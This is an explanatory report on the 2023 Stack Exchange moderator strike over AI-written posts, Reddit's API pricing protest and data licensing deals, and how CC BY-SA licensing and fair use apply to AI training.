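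Other volunteers joined the strike. A group called Charcoal, which runs a program called SmokeDetector that scans new posts across the network for spam, kept it offline during the strike. One contributor wrote that some sites received so much spam that moderators could not have kept up without SmokeDetector, even by working around the clock. Groups that close poor questions or run other automated checks on Stack Overflow also took part, and some ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting.

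The moderators organised the strike in a private channel on the chat service Discord, then recruited others through public posts and the open letter. Contributors also protested on the company's own sites by adding "on strike" to their usernames. In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) argue that moderators resisted by using the platform's features in new ways, and that this exposed how the company normally exercised power over them.

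The strike's effect on readers is harder to judge. In July, one user said there was no sign of it outside the policy forums and wondered whether the network needed volunteer moderators at all. In August, a moderator warned that new reports might wait a considerable time because so many were already in the queue. Both accounts are impressions unsupported by counts. The company had refused to reconsider in May but then spent several weeks negotiating, which is better evidence that the strike put pressure on it.

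### Was AI the cause?

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but was not its only cause. The older grievance people mentioned most was from 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning and for reasons it never made clear. Several moderators resigned in protest. A former moderator told the researchers that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, there would probably have been no strike, because people still trusted the company then.

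The researchers explain this using the economist Albert Hirschman's account of what people do when an organisation lets them down. They can complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"), and loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Stack Exchange's contributors had complained for years and felt ignored. They had no other site of similar size to go to, so many stayed but stopped working.

Other evidence supports this account. For their open letter, the strikers reused software from a 2019 protest, according to the moderator Mithical in *Special thanks to Mithical*. They also had a grievance they could not discuss in public. Shortly before the strike, staff had privately announced a major change to a basic part of the network and called it irrevocable. The company paused the change, but moderators had again learned of a decision after it was made.

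The company had rebuilt some trust since 2019, but not enough to survive a secret policy. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (jlericson, 2023) quotes the Stack Overflow moderator Machavity, who wrote that staff had "come a long way" since Monica's removal and praised how well they had worked with the community on a recent project. Machavity was dismayed that a single week had undone this.

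The study is better evidence of how strikers understood the dispute than of what caused it. Its 2,070 messages come from 15 discussions, which the researchers found by searching the policy forum for terms such as "strike" and "data dump". Each discussion also needed at least ten upvotes or downvotes, so less popular views may be missing. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through a Discord server that moderators had set up for the strike. The interviews began a year after the strike, so people may have remembered the events of 2019 as more important than they seemed at the time. Several of the 14 interviewees were former staff, but none was a current employee who could give the company's side. It is also impossible to test what would have happened if ChatGPT had appeared in 2015, before the events of 2019.

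### The August agreement

The company asked the strikers to choose three negotiators, and sent three of its own. They met on a private Discord server run jointly by a member of staff and a moderator. The company published the secret policy on 26 July, and the two sides announced their agreement on 2 August. Beaudette accepted it in writing as binding. These were the main terms:

- **AI-written posts:** Moderators may remove a post if it has one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones, and may suspend repeat offenders after a warning. Moderators, staff and experienced contributors develop the list of signs together, but a member of staff has to approve each one.
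- **New rules:** Moderators get at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network before it takes effect. The company must then publish it.
- **Secret orders:** Staff may not make moderators act against users without a public policy that supports it. The exact signs of abuse can stay secret if publishing them would help people avoid detection.
- **Product changes:** Staff will ask for comments on major changes early enough for the answers to make a difference.
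- **Data:** The company commits itself to maintaining the data dump, the API and a public search tool for the data, and to providing them for free.
- **Appeals:** Staff will investigate complaints about moderators and ask them to explain their decisions.
- **Press:** A member of the community team must approve any comment to journalists about moderation. Staff had angered moderators with what they told reporters during the strike.
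- **Breaches:** Moderators can vote that the company has broken its agreement with them, in which case it must reverse its action and apologise.

The company also promised to warn users who paste text into the answer box and to study how well moderators can recognise AI-written posts, which was the question at the centre of the dispute. The agreement set no date for the study.

Beaudette replaced the May policy with the new standard a few days later. He also apologised to moderators who felt that the old text had accused them of racism, though the agreement didn't require him to. The discussion on Stack Exchange shows that the company was willing to publish the list of signs, but the moderators asked it not to because people could use the list to disguise AI-written answers.

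The organisers withdrew the call to strike on 7 August, although each contributor remained free to stay away. Some accounts date the end of the strike to the agreement of 2 August, but 7 August is the better date because the negotiators had no authority to send anyone back to work. The groups involved held their own votes after the agreement, and moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike and the wider community 130 to 7.

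The procedure for breaches was weak because its provisional rules set a high threshold. A fifth of all moderators had to vote, and nine tenths of those voting had to agree. With 541 moderators, that meant at least about 108 votes, about 97 of them against the company. Only 50 moderators had voted on whether to end the strike. One former employee called the procedure performative.

### Which terms have held?

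The strikers' main gain has lasted. In July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still banned all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword the contributor's own answer. Other sites can still choose differently. Server Fault's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, in a copy from November 2025, allows AI-written text if the contributor credits it properly. Moderators will probably delete text that isn't properly credited, and may suspend people who keep posting it. The policy of May 2023 would have made both sites' rules nearly impossible to enforce.

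Stack Exchange has only partly kept its promise about data. According to its *Data dumps*, the dump is still free, but users must still tick a box accepting the 2024 condition against training language models. There were signs of this in 2023, when a contributor otherwise impressed by the settlement noticed that the company was still talking about "guardrails" for the dump and asked for a plain commitment to publish it permanently.

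The promise of consultation is the hardest to check because the company can ask for comments and then ignore them. In April 2024, lunarwatcher (2024), an elected Stack Overflow moderator, complained in *How to fix Stack Overflow* of "a long series of poorly thought-through features and changes" since the dispute began. This is one moderator's opinion and does not show that the company skipped the seven-day review. Some of the contributors Wu and colleagues interviewed also still distrusted the company and had begun to write elsewhere.

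The strikers won a right to be heard, but not a veto. The agreement did not cover contracts with AI developers, so they gained no say over the sale of access to their posts. Nine months later, the company announced its partnership with OpenAI.

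## Why did Reddit start charging for its data, and what did the protest change?

A week after Stack Exchange's moderators went on strike, Reddit's moderators began a larger protest but won much less. On 12 June 2023 they started closing thousands of forums because Reddit was about to charge for its API, which independent apps and moderation tools depended on. Reddit said it was charging because AI developers were taking valuable posts for free. The protesters mainly wanted to save the apps but failed. Reddit has since sold Google and OpenAI access to the posts, and plans to close the public API in March 2027.

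### New terms and a price list

The announcement of 18 April 2023 offered a "premium access point" to companies that needed more data or broader rights to use it, but gave no prices. Huffman told the New York Times that Reddit held conversations people would otherwise have only in therapy, or never. Gordon reported that Huffman objected to companies that profited from these conversations while "not returning any of that value to our users". Huffman said researchers and people who built moderation tools would keep free access.

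Reddit also changed the API's terms of use, which had not mentioned AI training before. Developers could no longer train a model on users' posts "without the express permission of rightsholders", according to The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*. Reddit's FAQ said that the permission had to come from Reddit, even though contributors keep the copyright in their posts. The new terms could not undo earlier data collection, and The Decoder pointed out that Common Crawl held more than a decade of Reddit posts.

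Reddit announced its prices at the end of May. From 1 July, a registered app could make 100 requests a minute for free, and more for $0.24 per thousand, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). Reddit said that 98% of apps would pay nothing, but the most popular apps made far more requests than the free limit allowed.

Apollo, an iPhone app for reading Reddit, had about 900,000 daily users and 50,000 paying subscribers. Its developer, Christian Selig, estimated that he would owe Reddit $20 million a year. His figures imply the following:

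- At $0.24 per thousand, $20 million pays for about 83 billion requests a year. That is nearly 160,000 a minute, or about 1,600 times the free limit.
- Each daily user would account for about 250 requests a day and cost $22 a year.
- If only the paying subscribers covered the bill, each would owe $400 a year.

Reddit earned $12.31 in advertising from each daily user in 2023, according to Waltenberger and colleagues. Apollo would therefore have paid nearly twice that amount per user.

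Huffman disputed Selig's estimate and said app developers had to cover their costs. He put the "pure infrastructure costs" of supporting these apps at about $10 million a year, according to Grantham-Philips (2023) in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*. If both figures were right, Apollo alone would have paid twice what all the apps cost Reddit to serve. A week earlier, Huffman had given a higher figure, "tens of millions of dollars", according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*.

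Selig also had about a month to find the money, and many of his subscribers had already paid for a year. Apollo closed, as did other apps, including Sync, BaconReader and Reddit Is Fun.

### Pushshift

Reddit had already cut off Pushshift, an archive that copied posts and comments through the API and let other people search or download them. Moderators used it to check users' posting histories, and academics used it to study Reddit. AI developers, including Dolma's makers, took training data from it.

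Reddit's own API was a poor substitute because it had no easy way to search by date. For *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023), researchers wanted every post from "Am I the Asshole" to train a model. They got a list of 1.6 million posts from Pushshift, then used Reddit's API to fetch the text. In *PETLP* (2025), researchers without such a list collected posts from 18 current affairs forums through the official API in June 2023 and found few that were more than about six months old.

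In May 2023 Reddit revoked Pushshift's access to the API, saying the service had broken its terms. Shortly before the blackout, Reddit agreed to restore the archive for moderators, but not for researchers or the public. AI developers who had downloaded the older data could keep using it, so the decision hindered future research more than it undid past training.

### The blackout

Moderators protested by setting their forums to "private", which shut out ordinary readers. Most planned to keep them closed for 48 hours. About 7,000 forums closed on the first day, and Reddit briefly crashed. By the end of the week, nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000 active forums had closed. More than 4,000 were still closed on 16 June, including r/music and r/videos, which had tens of millions of subscribers each.

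The organisers wanted lower prices so that the popular apps could survive. They also worried about moderation tools and about blind users, because the official app did not work properly with screen readers, according to Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted in Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). AI training was a smaller part of the argument. Platformer argued that Reddit had miscalculated by presenting the charges as a defence against AI, because losing an app affected users far more than ChatGPT's access to their posts. It added that people who already disliked AI training would be especially galled to see Reddit package their posts for sale.

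Reddit made its main concessions before the blackout began. Moderation tools and bots would keep free access to the API, and some non-commercial apps for disabled people would be exempt from the fees. In a statement that a contributor quoted in *r/Haskell is going dark*, Reddit also promised that if moderation tools broke, "we will work with you to fix them". Reddit said that moderators already took 93% of their actions through its website and its own apps, but that figure does not show how many moderators needed another app for part of their work.

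Reddit made no further concessions after the forums closed. Huffman told staff in a leaked memo that the protest would "pass as well", according to Platformer's *Reddit doubles down*. Moderators of more than 300 forums responded by pledging to keep them closed indefinitely. Reddit then warned that it would find new moderators for large forums that stayed private against their members' wishes. It denied punishing anyone for protesting and said it was enforcing an existing code of conduct.

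Reddit's threats forced many forums to reopen, and the blackout largely failed, according to GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout*, an account from a university research group, although a few forums stayed private. MIT Media Lab's *Going Dark* describes a more successful protest in July 2015, when moderators closed 2,278 forums and persuaded the company to negotiate. The 2023 protest was about four times as large, but it threatened a plan to raise revenue just as Reddit was preparing to sell shares to the public.

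The form of the protest also mattered, because Reddit's moderators had mainly changed a setting that the company could change back, while Stack Exchange's strikers withheld work that the company could not easily do itself. In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to ask permission before making a public forum private or labelling it as adult, unless the forum is less than 30 days old or has fewer than 5,000 members, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space*.

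### Did people leave?

Waltenberger and colleagues studied whether the app users left. Reddit does not reveal which app someone posts from, so the researchers treated as app users the 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of the apps between January and November 2023. They then collected the 5.4 million comments these users had made anywhere on Reddit and compared the four months before the protest with the four months after the shutdown. They also counted the people who commented in the ten forums this group used most.

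| Group | Daily average | Feb–May 2023 | Aug–Nov 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users | Active users | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| App users | Comments | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| App users who had threatened to leave | Active users | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Everyone in the ten forums | Active users | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% |

The shutdown drove some people away. On 30 June, the last day the apps worked, 331 of the app users made their final comment of the period, compared with an average of about six a day over the previous six months.

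The researchers conclude that 22% of app users left permanently because of the shutdown. That figure is probably too high, because some users always leave and the researchers had no comparison group of similar people who used the official app. At six a day, about 1,100 of the 9,125 would have stopped commenting within six months anyway. Many of these may have been occasional users who barely affected the daily averages, so it is hard to say how much of the 22% they explain.

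The drop of 0.4% in the ten popular forums was well within normal variation, and the researchers found no sign of wider damage to Reddit. But these were very large forums about subjects such as news, politics and sport, where new commenters easily replace those who leave. The results would not reveal whether a small forum had lost its three best-informed members. The news also differed between the two periods. War broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, which may have brought extra people to r/worldnews. The study did not measure moderation, so it cannot show whether spam increased or moderators did less work.

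Few people moved to a rival. Lemmy, a network of independently run forums similar to Reddit, grew from 1,385 active users in June to about 69,000 in July, then fell to about 32,000. Reddit had 73 million daily users at the time. For most people, installing the official app was much easier than persuading a whole community to move.

### AI developers or rival apps?

Critics suspected that Reddit was using AI as an excuse. Apollo and similar apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit, which was about to sell shares, had a reason to get rid of the apps. According to Gordon, an app developer had said in April that Reddit's staff mentioned "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app" during calls.

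The price list supports the critics. A charge per request is expensive for an app that contacts Reddit whenever somebody opens a thread, but cheap for an AI developer who copies each post once. The Dolma dataset started with 378 million Reddit posts and comments. Even requesting each one separately would have cost about $91,000 at Reddit's listed price. Google later agreed to pay $60 million a year. The ban on training without permission, rather than the price, gave AI developers a reason to negotiate, and Reddit could have imposed that ban without charging the apps anything.

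Reddit stood to gain more from AI developers than from closing the apps. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that users of the closed apps who stayed on Reddit brought in an extra $16 million to $18 million a year in advertising. They assume that these users were worth as much to advertisers as the average user, which may understate the value of people keen enough to seek out a special app. Even so, Google's contract alone was worth more than three times that estimate.

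Huffman's reason explains why Reddit changed its terms, but not why it set a price the apps could not pay. Reddit more likely set that price to bring the apps' users back to its own app and its advertising. Both changes also helped Reddit prepare for its share sale. Luke Stein, a finance professor, told Grantham-Philips that Reddit was probably under pressure to show investors that it had other sources of revenue.

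### What the licences have earned

Reddit said in its share sale documents that it had signed data licensing deals in January 2024 worth $203 million over two to three years, and that it expected at least $66.4 million of this in 2024. OpenAI signed another deal with Reddit in May 2024.

In March 2024, days before its shares began trading, Reddit disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was looking into its sale of users' posts for AI training. Reddit said it did not believe it had done anything unfair or deceptive. The inquiry was about how Reddit sold the posts, so it does not help settle why the company charged the apps.

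Reddit still earns much less from licensing than from advertising. It includes licensing income in "other revenue", along with smaller items such as subscriptions, so the published figures are an upper limit on what licensing brings in. Reddit (2025) reported other revenue of $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 7% from a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that it was $48 million a year later, out of total revenue of $895 million. Its growth had risen to 35%, but advertising grew faster, so other revenue fell from 6.2% of the total to 5.4%.

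Investors had hoped Reddit would announce new licensing deals with its results for the second quarter of 2026. It announced none, and its shares fell 21%, their worst drop ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

The Google contract was also in doubt by then. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports in July that Reddit would not extend it. According to *Reddit与谷歌AI协议谈判遇阻 股价重挫近6%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, talks had stalled because Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions at the top of the search page, were reducing visits to Reddit. Reddit may not have wanted to keep selling posts to Google if Google's use of them drew readers away.

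Reddit's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $3.4 billion a year, so losing less than 2% of it would cancel out Google's $60 million. In October Reddit warned that if visits from search engines kept falling, its 130 million daily users could drop by more than a tenth in the fourth quarter. The effect on revenue would be smaller because, as Rijo notes, people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Ending the contract with Google might not bring the visitors back, since Google could still summarise other websites.

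### Who lost access

Academics suffered the most immediate losses. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes Reddit's change as part of a wider retreat from open APIs. Around 2010, many platform companies voluntarily opened their APIs, and researchers built their methods around that access. Facebook, Twitter and then Reddit later restricted it, and researchers had no way to stop them.

Many researchers now rely on copies of Reddit's data. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) uses a Pushshift collection that covers 20,000 popular forums but ends in December 2022. Waltenberger and colleagues used Arctic Shift, a newer archive maintained by one person. Researchers can still use these copies to study past discussions, but those who need current posts depend on Reddit or on volunteers such as Arctic Shift's maintainer.

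For researchers, needing Reddit's permission can be a larger obstacle than the price. *Reddit blackout announcements*, a collection of pinned posts gathered from 5,351 forums on 11 and 12 June 2023, says the new prices made such work unaffordable without outside funding. Yet at 100 free requests a minute, a program could contact all of those forums in about an hour. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires explicit approval before anyone uses the API to collect data. In 2024 Reddit started a programme called Reddit for Researchers, to which academics can apply. Huffman promised free access for research, but that access is now limited to projects Reddit approves.

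In August 2025, Reddit said it would restrict the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of web pages. The Wayback Machine could still save Reddit's home page, but not discussion threads, comments or user profiles. Reddit said that AI companies had been scraping its posts from the archive, and that the archive kept posts after users had deleted them. Both concerns are reasonable, but the restriction may leave historians and journalists with no independent record of what people wrote.

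Small businesses have closed too. GummySearch, a market research tool for learning what Reddit users wanted, shut down in November 2025. The company said it closed to comply with Reddit's API policies, which forbid commercial applications (GummySearch, 2025).

Reddit is now ending public access through its API and RSS feeds. Developers have to move their apps and bots to its Developer Platform, where they run inside Reddit's system, and Reddit has offered $1 million to help them, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). The company says it wants to reduce scraping and automated abuse. It set 31 October 2026 as the last day for new requests to use the public API and will end the remaining access in March 2027, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). It also set 13 November as the end date for RSS feeds, which let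 people follow a forum from another program. Moderators have an alternative for common alerts, but other readers have none.

The moderation tools that Reddit promised free API access in 2023 will therefore lose it, and their makers, many of them volunteers, will have to rebuild them on Reddit's platform. But Reddit will keep its agreements with companies that already pay for the data, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

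## Does a CC BY-SA licence allow AI training?

Stack Exchange contributors, unlike Reddit's, have already licensed their posts to everyone. Under CC BY-SA, an AI developer may copy the posts and train a model in private without crediting anyone. The developer must credit authors and share adaptations under the same licence only if it makes something public and copyright law requires permission to do so. Most of the dispute is about whether a trained model, or the text it generates, meets both conditions.

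### What the licence requires

Version 4.0 of the licence covers Ana's answer. Under the Creative Commons legal text for that version, the author gives up royalties as far as the law allows. The permission extends to media and formats "whether now known or hereafter created", so it is hard to argue that the licence excludes AI training just because nobody foresaw it.

People who share the work publicly can give credit in any reasonable way, such as linking to a page with the author's name or pseudonym and the licence details. If they share an adaptation, they can use the same version of CC BY-SA, a later one, or a licence that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent.

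The licence also forbids them to add terms or technical locks that restrict what recipients may do with the work. Anyone who breaks these rules loses the right to use the work, but regains that right if they fix the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

The licence conditions don't apply to uses that the law allows without permission, as Creative Commons repeats in *ShareAlike interpretation*. Copyright protects only original expression, not facts or ideas. Ana's single line of code is probably too short, and too closely dictated by how Python works, to be protected. The answer's forty votes are a fact, so a developer who used only the vote counts would probably not need a licence either. The conditions matter more for longer writing. Suppose Ana also wrote three paragraphs explaining why the code keeps the items in order.

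### From download to corpus

A developer who downloads Ana's answer makes a copy, which the licence permits. Nobody outside the company receives the copy, so neither condition applies. The same is true if the developer adds the answer to a private corpus (the collection of text used for training) and removes the web formatting, because the licence does not treat technical changes of format as adaptations.

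The answer would differ under the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. Creative Commons explains that this restriction covers every use that needs copyright permission, starting with the first copy.

If the developer publishes the corpus, however, it shares Ana's paragraphs with the public and has to credit her. For Stack Exchange posts, the corpus can include the author's name, which the site displays, and the licence version, which Stack Exchange says appears in each post's timeline.

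Share-alike adds little at this point. Ana's answer stays under CC BY-SA, but storing a news article in the same corpus does not bring the article under the licence. Europe is a partial exception because its law gives some database makers a separate right over large extracts. Where that right applies, the licence can treat the new database, but not the individual items in it, as an adaptation.

### Is a trained model an adaptation?

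The licence defines an adaptation as material based on the work that alters or transforms it in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. People who think a model is an adaptation can argue that training transforms the text into the model's parameters, and that the model would not exist without the text. Models also memorise some passages. If someone can extract a contributor's paragraphs from a model, the model seems to contain a copy of them, even if they aren't readable in its file. Share-alike is also meant to ensure that people can share what others build from shared work, and exempting AI models would exclude some of the most valuable things built from it.

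The opposing argument is that copyright protects Ana's wording, which a model mostly does not keep. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) describes training as a way to capture statistical patterns, such as the structure of language and basic facts about the world. One answer among billions of documents may leave no recognisable trace. On this view, a model that has learned from Ana's explanation without memorising it is not an adaptation of it, just as the knowledge a programmer gains from reading it is not an adaptation.

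*Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*, a legal analysis, identifies three obstacles to applying the share-alike condition. Anyone applying it has to establish which acts during training copyright covers, work out how legal exceptions affect the licence, and find protected traces of the original works. The third is as much a practical problem as a legal one because, according to Creative Commons, the only way to know that a model has memorised something is to get it to produce text substantially similar to the original.

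Models memorise repeated text more readily, so the case against treating a model as an adaptation is weaker for a popular answer that other websites have copied many times than for a post that occurs once in the training data.

Even if a model is an adaptation, share-alike applies only if the developer shares it. Offering the model for download counts as sharing, but selling access to a model kept on the company's own servers does not. Share-alike could therefore burden developers of open models but not developers of closed ones, even though the licence is designed to keep work open.

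Creative Commons says cautious developers can comply simply by using the same licence when they publicly share models or outputs based on share-alike material. It warns that this advice assumes the strictest reading of the law, so developers who follow it will probably do more than they have to.

### When a chatbot repeats the answer

If a chatbot explains in new words that Python dictionaries keep their items in order, it conveys a fact, so the developer has no obligations to Ana under the licence. If it reproduces two of her paragraphs almost word for word, the developer has probably shared her work. The licence's definition of sharing includes making material available to members of the public at a time and place they choose, which describes a chatbot well. The developer would then have to credit Ana, unless an exception such as fair use covered the copying. Share-alike would also apply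 if the chatbot changed her text enough to make an adaptation.

Contributors have the clearest case when a model reproduces their posts, because they can compare the two texts without settling how the law classifies a model. This case is also fairly narrow. Creative Commons calls memorisation "generally uncommon", and developers can block outputs that closely match their training data.

Share-alike is also difficult to apply to the chatbot's reply. ERCIM News argues that text produced by AI without enough human input has no copyright, so nobody can put it under a Creative Commons licence. Ana would still own the copyright in any of her wording that the reply contained. A reply could therefore include two paragraphs under CC BY-SA, surrounded by text that anyone may use freely.

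### Can developers credit millions of authors?

Developers can credit their training data as a whole by naming the collections they used or listing the web addresses. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) points out that a list of millions of links may help other developers but means little to most readers. A developer may also know where a page came from without knowing who wrote each part of it. This is a weaker reason for not crediting individual writers on Stack Exchange, where every answer is labelled with a name.

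Crediting the people whose writing influenced a particular output is much harder, unless the chatbot has just looked up their pages. Hundreds of pages in the training data may contain the same information as Ana's answer, so it is difficult to measure how much her answer affected one reply.

Near-verbatim text is easier to trace than general influence. OLMoTrace, an Allen Institute for AI tool that Creative Commons lists as further reading, searches a model's training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. Such a search requires access to the training data, which commercial developers have for their own models.

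The licence's flexibility about how to give credit helps developers. Creative Commons suggests that credit for training could be a link to the source of the dataset. One contributor proposed that a cautious developer could publish a list of everyone who has written on Stack Exchange. Such a list might satisfy the licence's wording, but Ana would be one name among millions, and nothing would connect her to her answer. A reader could not use the list to check the code, and it would do nothing for her reputation. Creative Commons accepts that a lack of credit can damage the way people share knowledge, but warns that impractical requirements can stop legitimate reuse.

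### Fair use in the United States

The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyright works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. If fair use covers both training a model and releasing it, the developer does not have to give credit or release the model under the same licence. The courts' view of fair use therefore matters more than the wording of CC BY-SA. In January 2026, Creative Commons counted more than 50 American copyright suits over AI training and noted that judges were deciding the question case by case.

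In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. He contrasted that library with Google's book-scanning project, in which Google and university libraries had taken great care to secure the copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that training on copyright works without permission would often be illegal.

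Alsup's distinction favours developers who used the old data dumps, since Stack Exchange, Inc. published them for anyone to download. Chhabria's reasoning helps contributors more, because chatbots compete with forum answers. But Ana never charged for her writing, so she would struggle to show lost sales. Stack Exchange can show that it has lost visitors, but it doesn't own the copyright in her answer.

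On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool. The court held that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The ruling leaves open whether training a chatbot is fair use. It is still a warning to developers whose product competes with the source of its training data, as a chatbot that answers programming questions arguably does.

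Those three cases did not involve open licences. An earlier ruling, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), established that breaking the credit terms of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright, even if the software was free. Contributors could cite that ruling against an AI developer who needed the licence and ignored its conditions, but it would not help them against a fair use defence.

The dispute over GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, is closer to Ana's situation. In 2022 programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit its licences required. In 2024 the judge dismissed a claim that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies. He let their claim for breach of the open-source licences continue. The order shows that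 a claim can depend heavily on finding close matches in the output, but it did not decide whether training on openly licensed code breaks the licence.

### The European exception

European Union law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It covers works the developer can lawfully access. Outside scientific research, it applies only if the copyright owner has not opted out in a machine-readable form. Creative Commons treats AI training as a kind of text and data mining, though it notes that people still debate the exception's scope and how opting out should work.

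The opt-out fits Stack Exchange badly because Ana owns the copyright in her answer, while the company controls the site's robots.txt file. CC BY-SA itself is also hard to read as an opt-out, because its terms do not limit uses that are lawful without the licence.

A valid opt-out also cannot prevent training on an openly licensed post. The developer could no longer rely on the exception, but could still copy Ana's answer under CC BY-SA. It would then have to meet the licence's conditions, including giving credit, when sharing anything the licence covers.

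Creative Commons takes a similar view of its licences in general. In *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training*, it says that copyright often permits AI training and that its licence conditions therefore have "limited application to machine reuse". It reviewed its advice in September 2026 in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, where it still encouraged people to share openly but conceded that licensing alone cannot solve the problems AI raises. It is also developing CC signals, a separate way for people to state their wishes.

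### What contributors grant the company

The Stack Exchange user agreement in force in April 2023 placed contributors' posts under CC BY-SA and also gave the company a perpetual right to copy, distribute and "commercially exploit" them. This is lawful in principle, because authors can license the same work to different people on different terms. Contributors disagreed about how far the company's additional right went.

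Some users thought the company's terms gave it the right to use their posts without credit, and to sell that right to AI developers. Others pointed out that the right covered what was "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as running the network and preventing security problems, and that the same passage required attribution for public content. The "reasonably necessary" limit is weak because the terms gave those purposes only as examples. But the terms did not mention resale or sublicensing, which one would expect in a contract meant to allow them.

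The age of a post may also matter. Until 2018, the terms allowed the company to use posts, and to let others use them, "in order to provide the Services". Selling training data does not seem necessary for that, so the company may have weaker rights over answers from 2012 than over Ana's.

When the company announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2024, a contributor asked whether it was licensing posts on any terms other than CC BY-SA. OpenAI has the same duties as everyone else if it relies on the public licence, but if it has bought broader rights, its duties depend on the contract.

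In *Ongoing community data protection* (2024), Stack Overflow describes in general terms what its partners buy, which is filtered data through an API, better accuracy and less legal risk. It also promises contributors credit and investment in the sites. The company treats access as a subscription, and partners that lose access must retrain their models without the data. CC BY-SA, by contrast, is irrevocable for people who keep to its terms. A developer that signs such a contract may therefore be agreeing to give up a use that the public licence would have allowed forever, in return for newer data and a lower risk of being sued.

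### The move from version 3.0 to 4.0

The company had tried to change the terms of reuse before AI training became an issue. In 2015 it proposed moving code in posts to the MIT licence, a software licence with no share-alike condition. It postponed the plan indefinitely after contributors objected, according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*, a critical wiki page from a group that preserves websites.

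A larger dispute followed in September 2019, when Ellis, a member of staff, announced in *Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow have moved to CC BY-SA 4.0* that all contributions would now be available under version 4.0. The company had added a link to that version to its user agreement in May 2018, but in early 2019 the footer of its sites still named version 3.0.

The announcement also covered posts written before May 2018, whose authors owned the copyright and had agreed to version 3.0 or 2.5. Someone who adapts a work under version 3.0 may release the adaptation under a later version, but that does not change the licence on the original. Cellio (2021) recalls that contributors objected to the company's declaration that older posts had moved to version 4.0, which she says violated version 3.0, and not to the terms of version 4.0 itself. Cellio is not a neutral witness, because her removal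 as a moderator in 2019 became a grievance in the later strike. But the company later blamed an internal misunderstanding and went back to assigning each post a version according to its date, which supports her on this point.

All three versions require attribution and share-alike, so for AI developers they differ less than the argument suggests. A developer who publishes a corpus has to label the posts correctly. Unlike version 3.0, version 4.0 gives developers 30 days to fix a breach and recover the right to use the work.

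### The 2024 conditions on the data dump

*Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (Stack Overflow, 2014) described the data dump as part of the company's commitment to the Creative Commons licence. Ten years later, the company wanted people to accept conditions before downloading the file. Under the first version of those conditions, they had to promise not to transfer the file to anyone else without Stack Overflow's permission.

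In the discussion in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process*, Philippe Beaudette said that projects that reused the dump could still have it, and that the company would not refuse someone because of what a later recipient might do. Zach Lipton, a contributor, asked whether those projects could also keep publishing their converted copies. He noted that collecting the whole network would now mean filling in 364 separate download forms instead of making one download.

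The company then dropped the ban on transfers. Downloaders still tick a box to accept the revised wording, a statement about language models that Archive Team reproduces. Under it, the company may refuse future downloads to those who distribute the file for training such a model. It includes no penalty for someone who trains a model without passing the file on.

AMtwo, the former database administrator who switched off the dump in 2023, argued that restricting commercial use broke both CC BY-SA and the company's own terms. A promise not to train a model looks like the kind of added term that the licence forbids. AMtwo thought the company could legitimately act only against people who broke the licence, for example by failing to give credit.

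The company has two possible defences. The ban on added terms applies to people who use the work under CC BY-SA. If the company distributes the dump under the broader right in its user agreement, it may not need the public licence, and the ban may not apply. Its second defence could be that it has only set terms for a service. CC BY-SA does not oblige anyone to keep supplying copies, so the company could stop publishing the dump, and refusing future files to one person does not limit how that person can use the file they already have.

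The second defence is better than the first. The company tells contributors and readers that the posts are under CC BY-SA, so it would be awkward for it to claim that the dump of those posts is not under the same licence. But a threat to withhold the next file can discourage people from using their rights in this one, and a court could regard that as a restriction. Contributors had asked the company to explain the legal position, and Beaudette promised an answer in July 2024. At the end of August, a contributor complained under *Data dumps updates and bug fixes (2024)* that the answer had not arrived.

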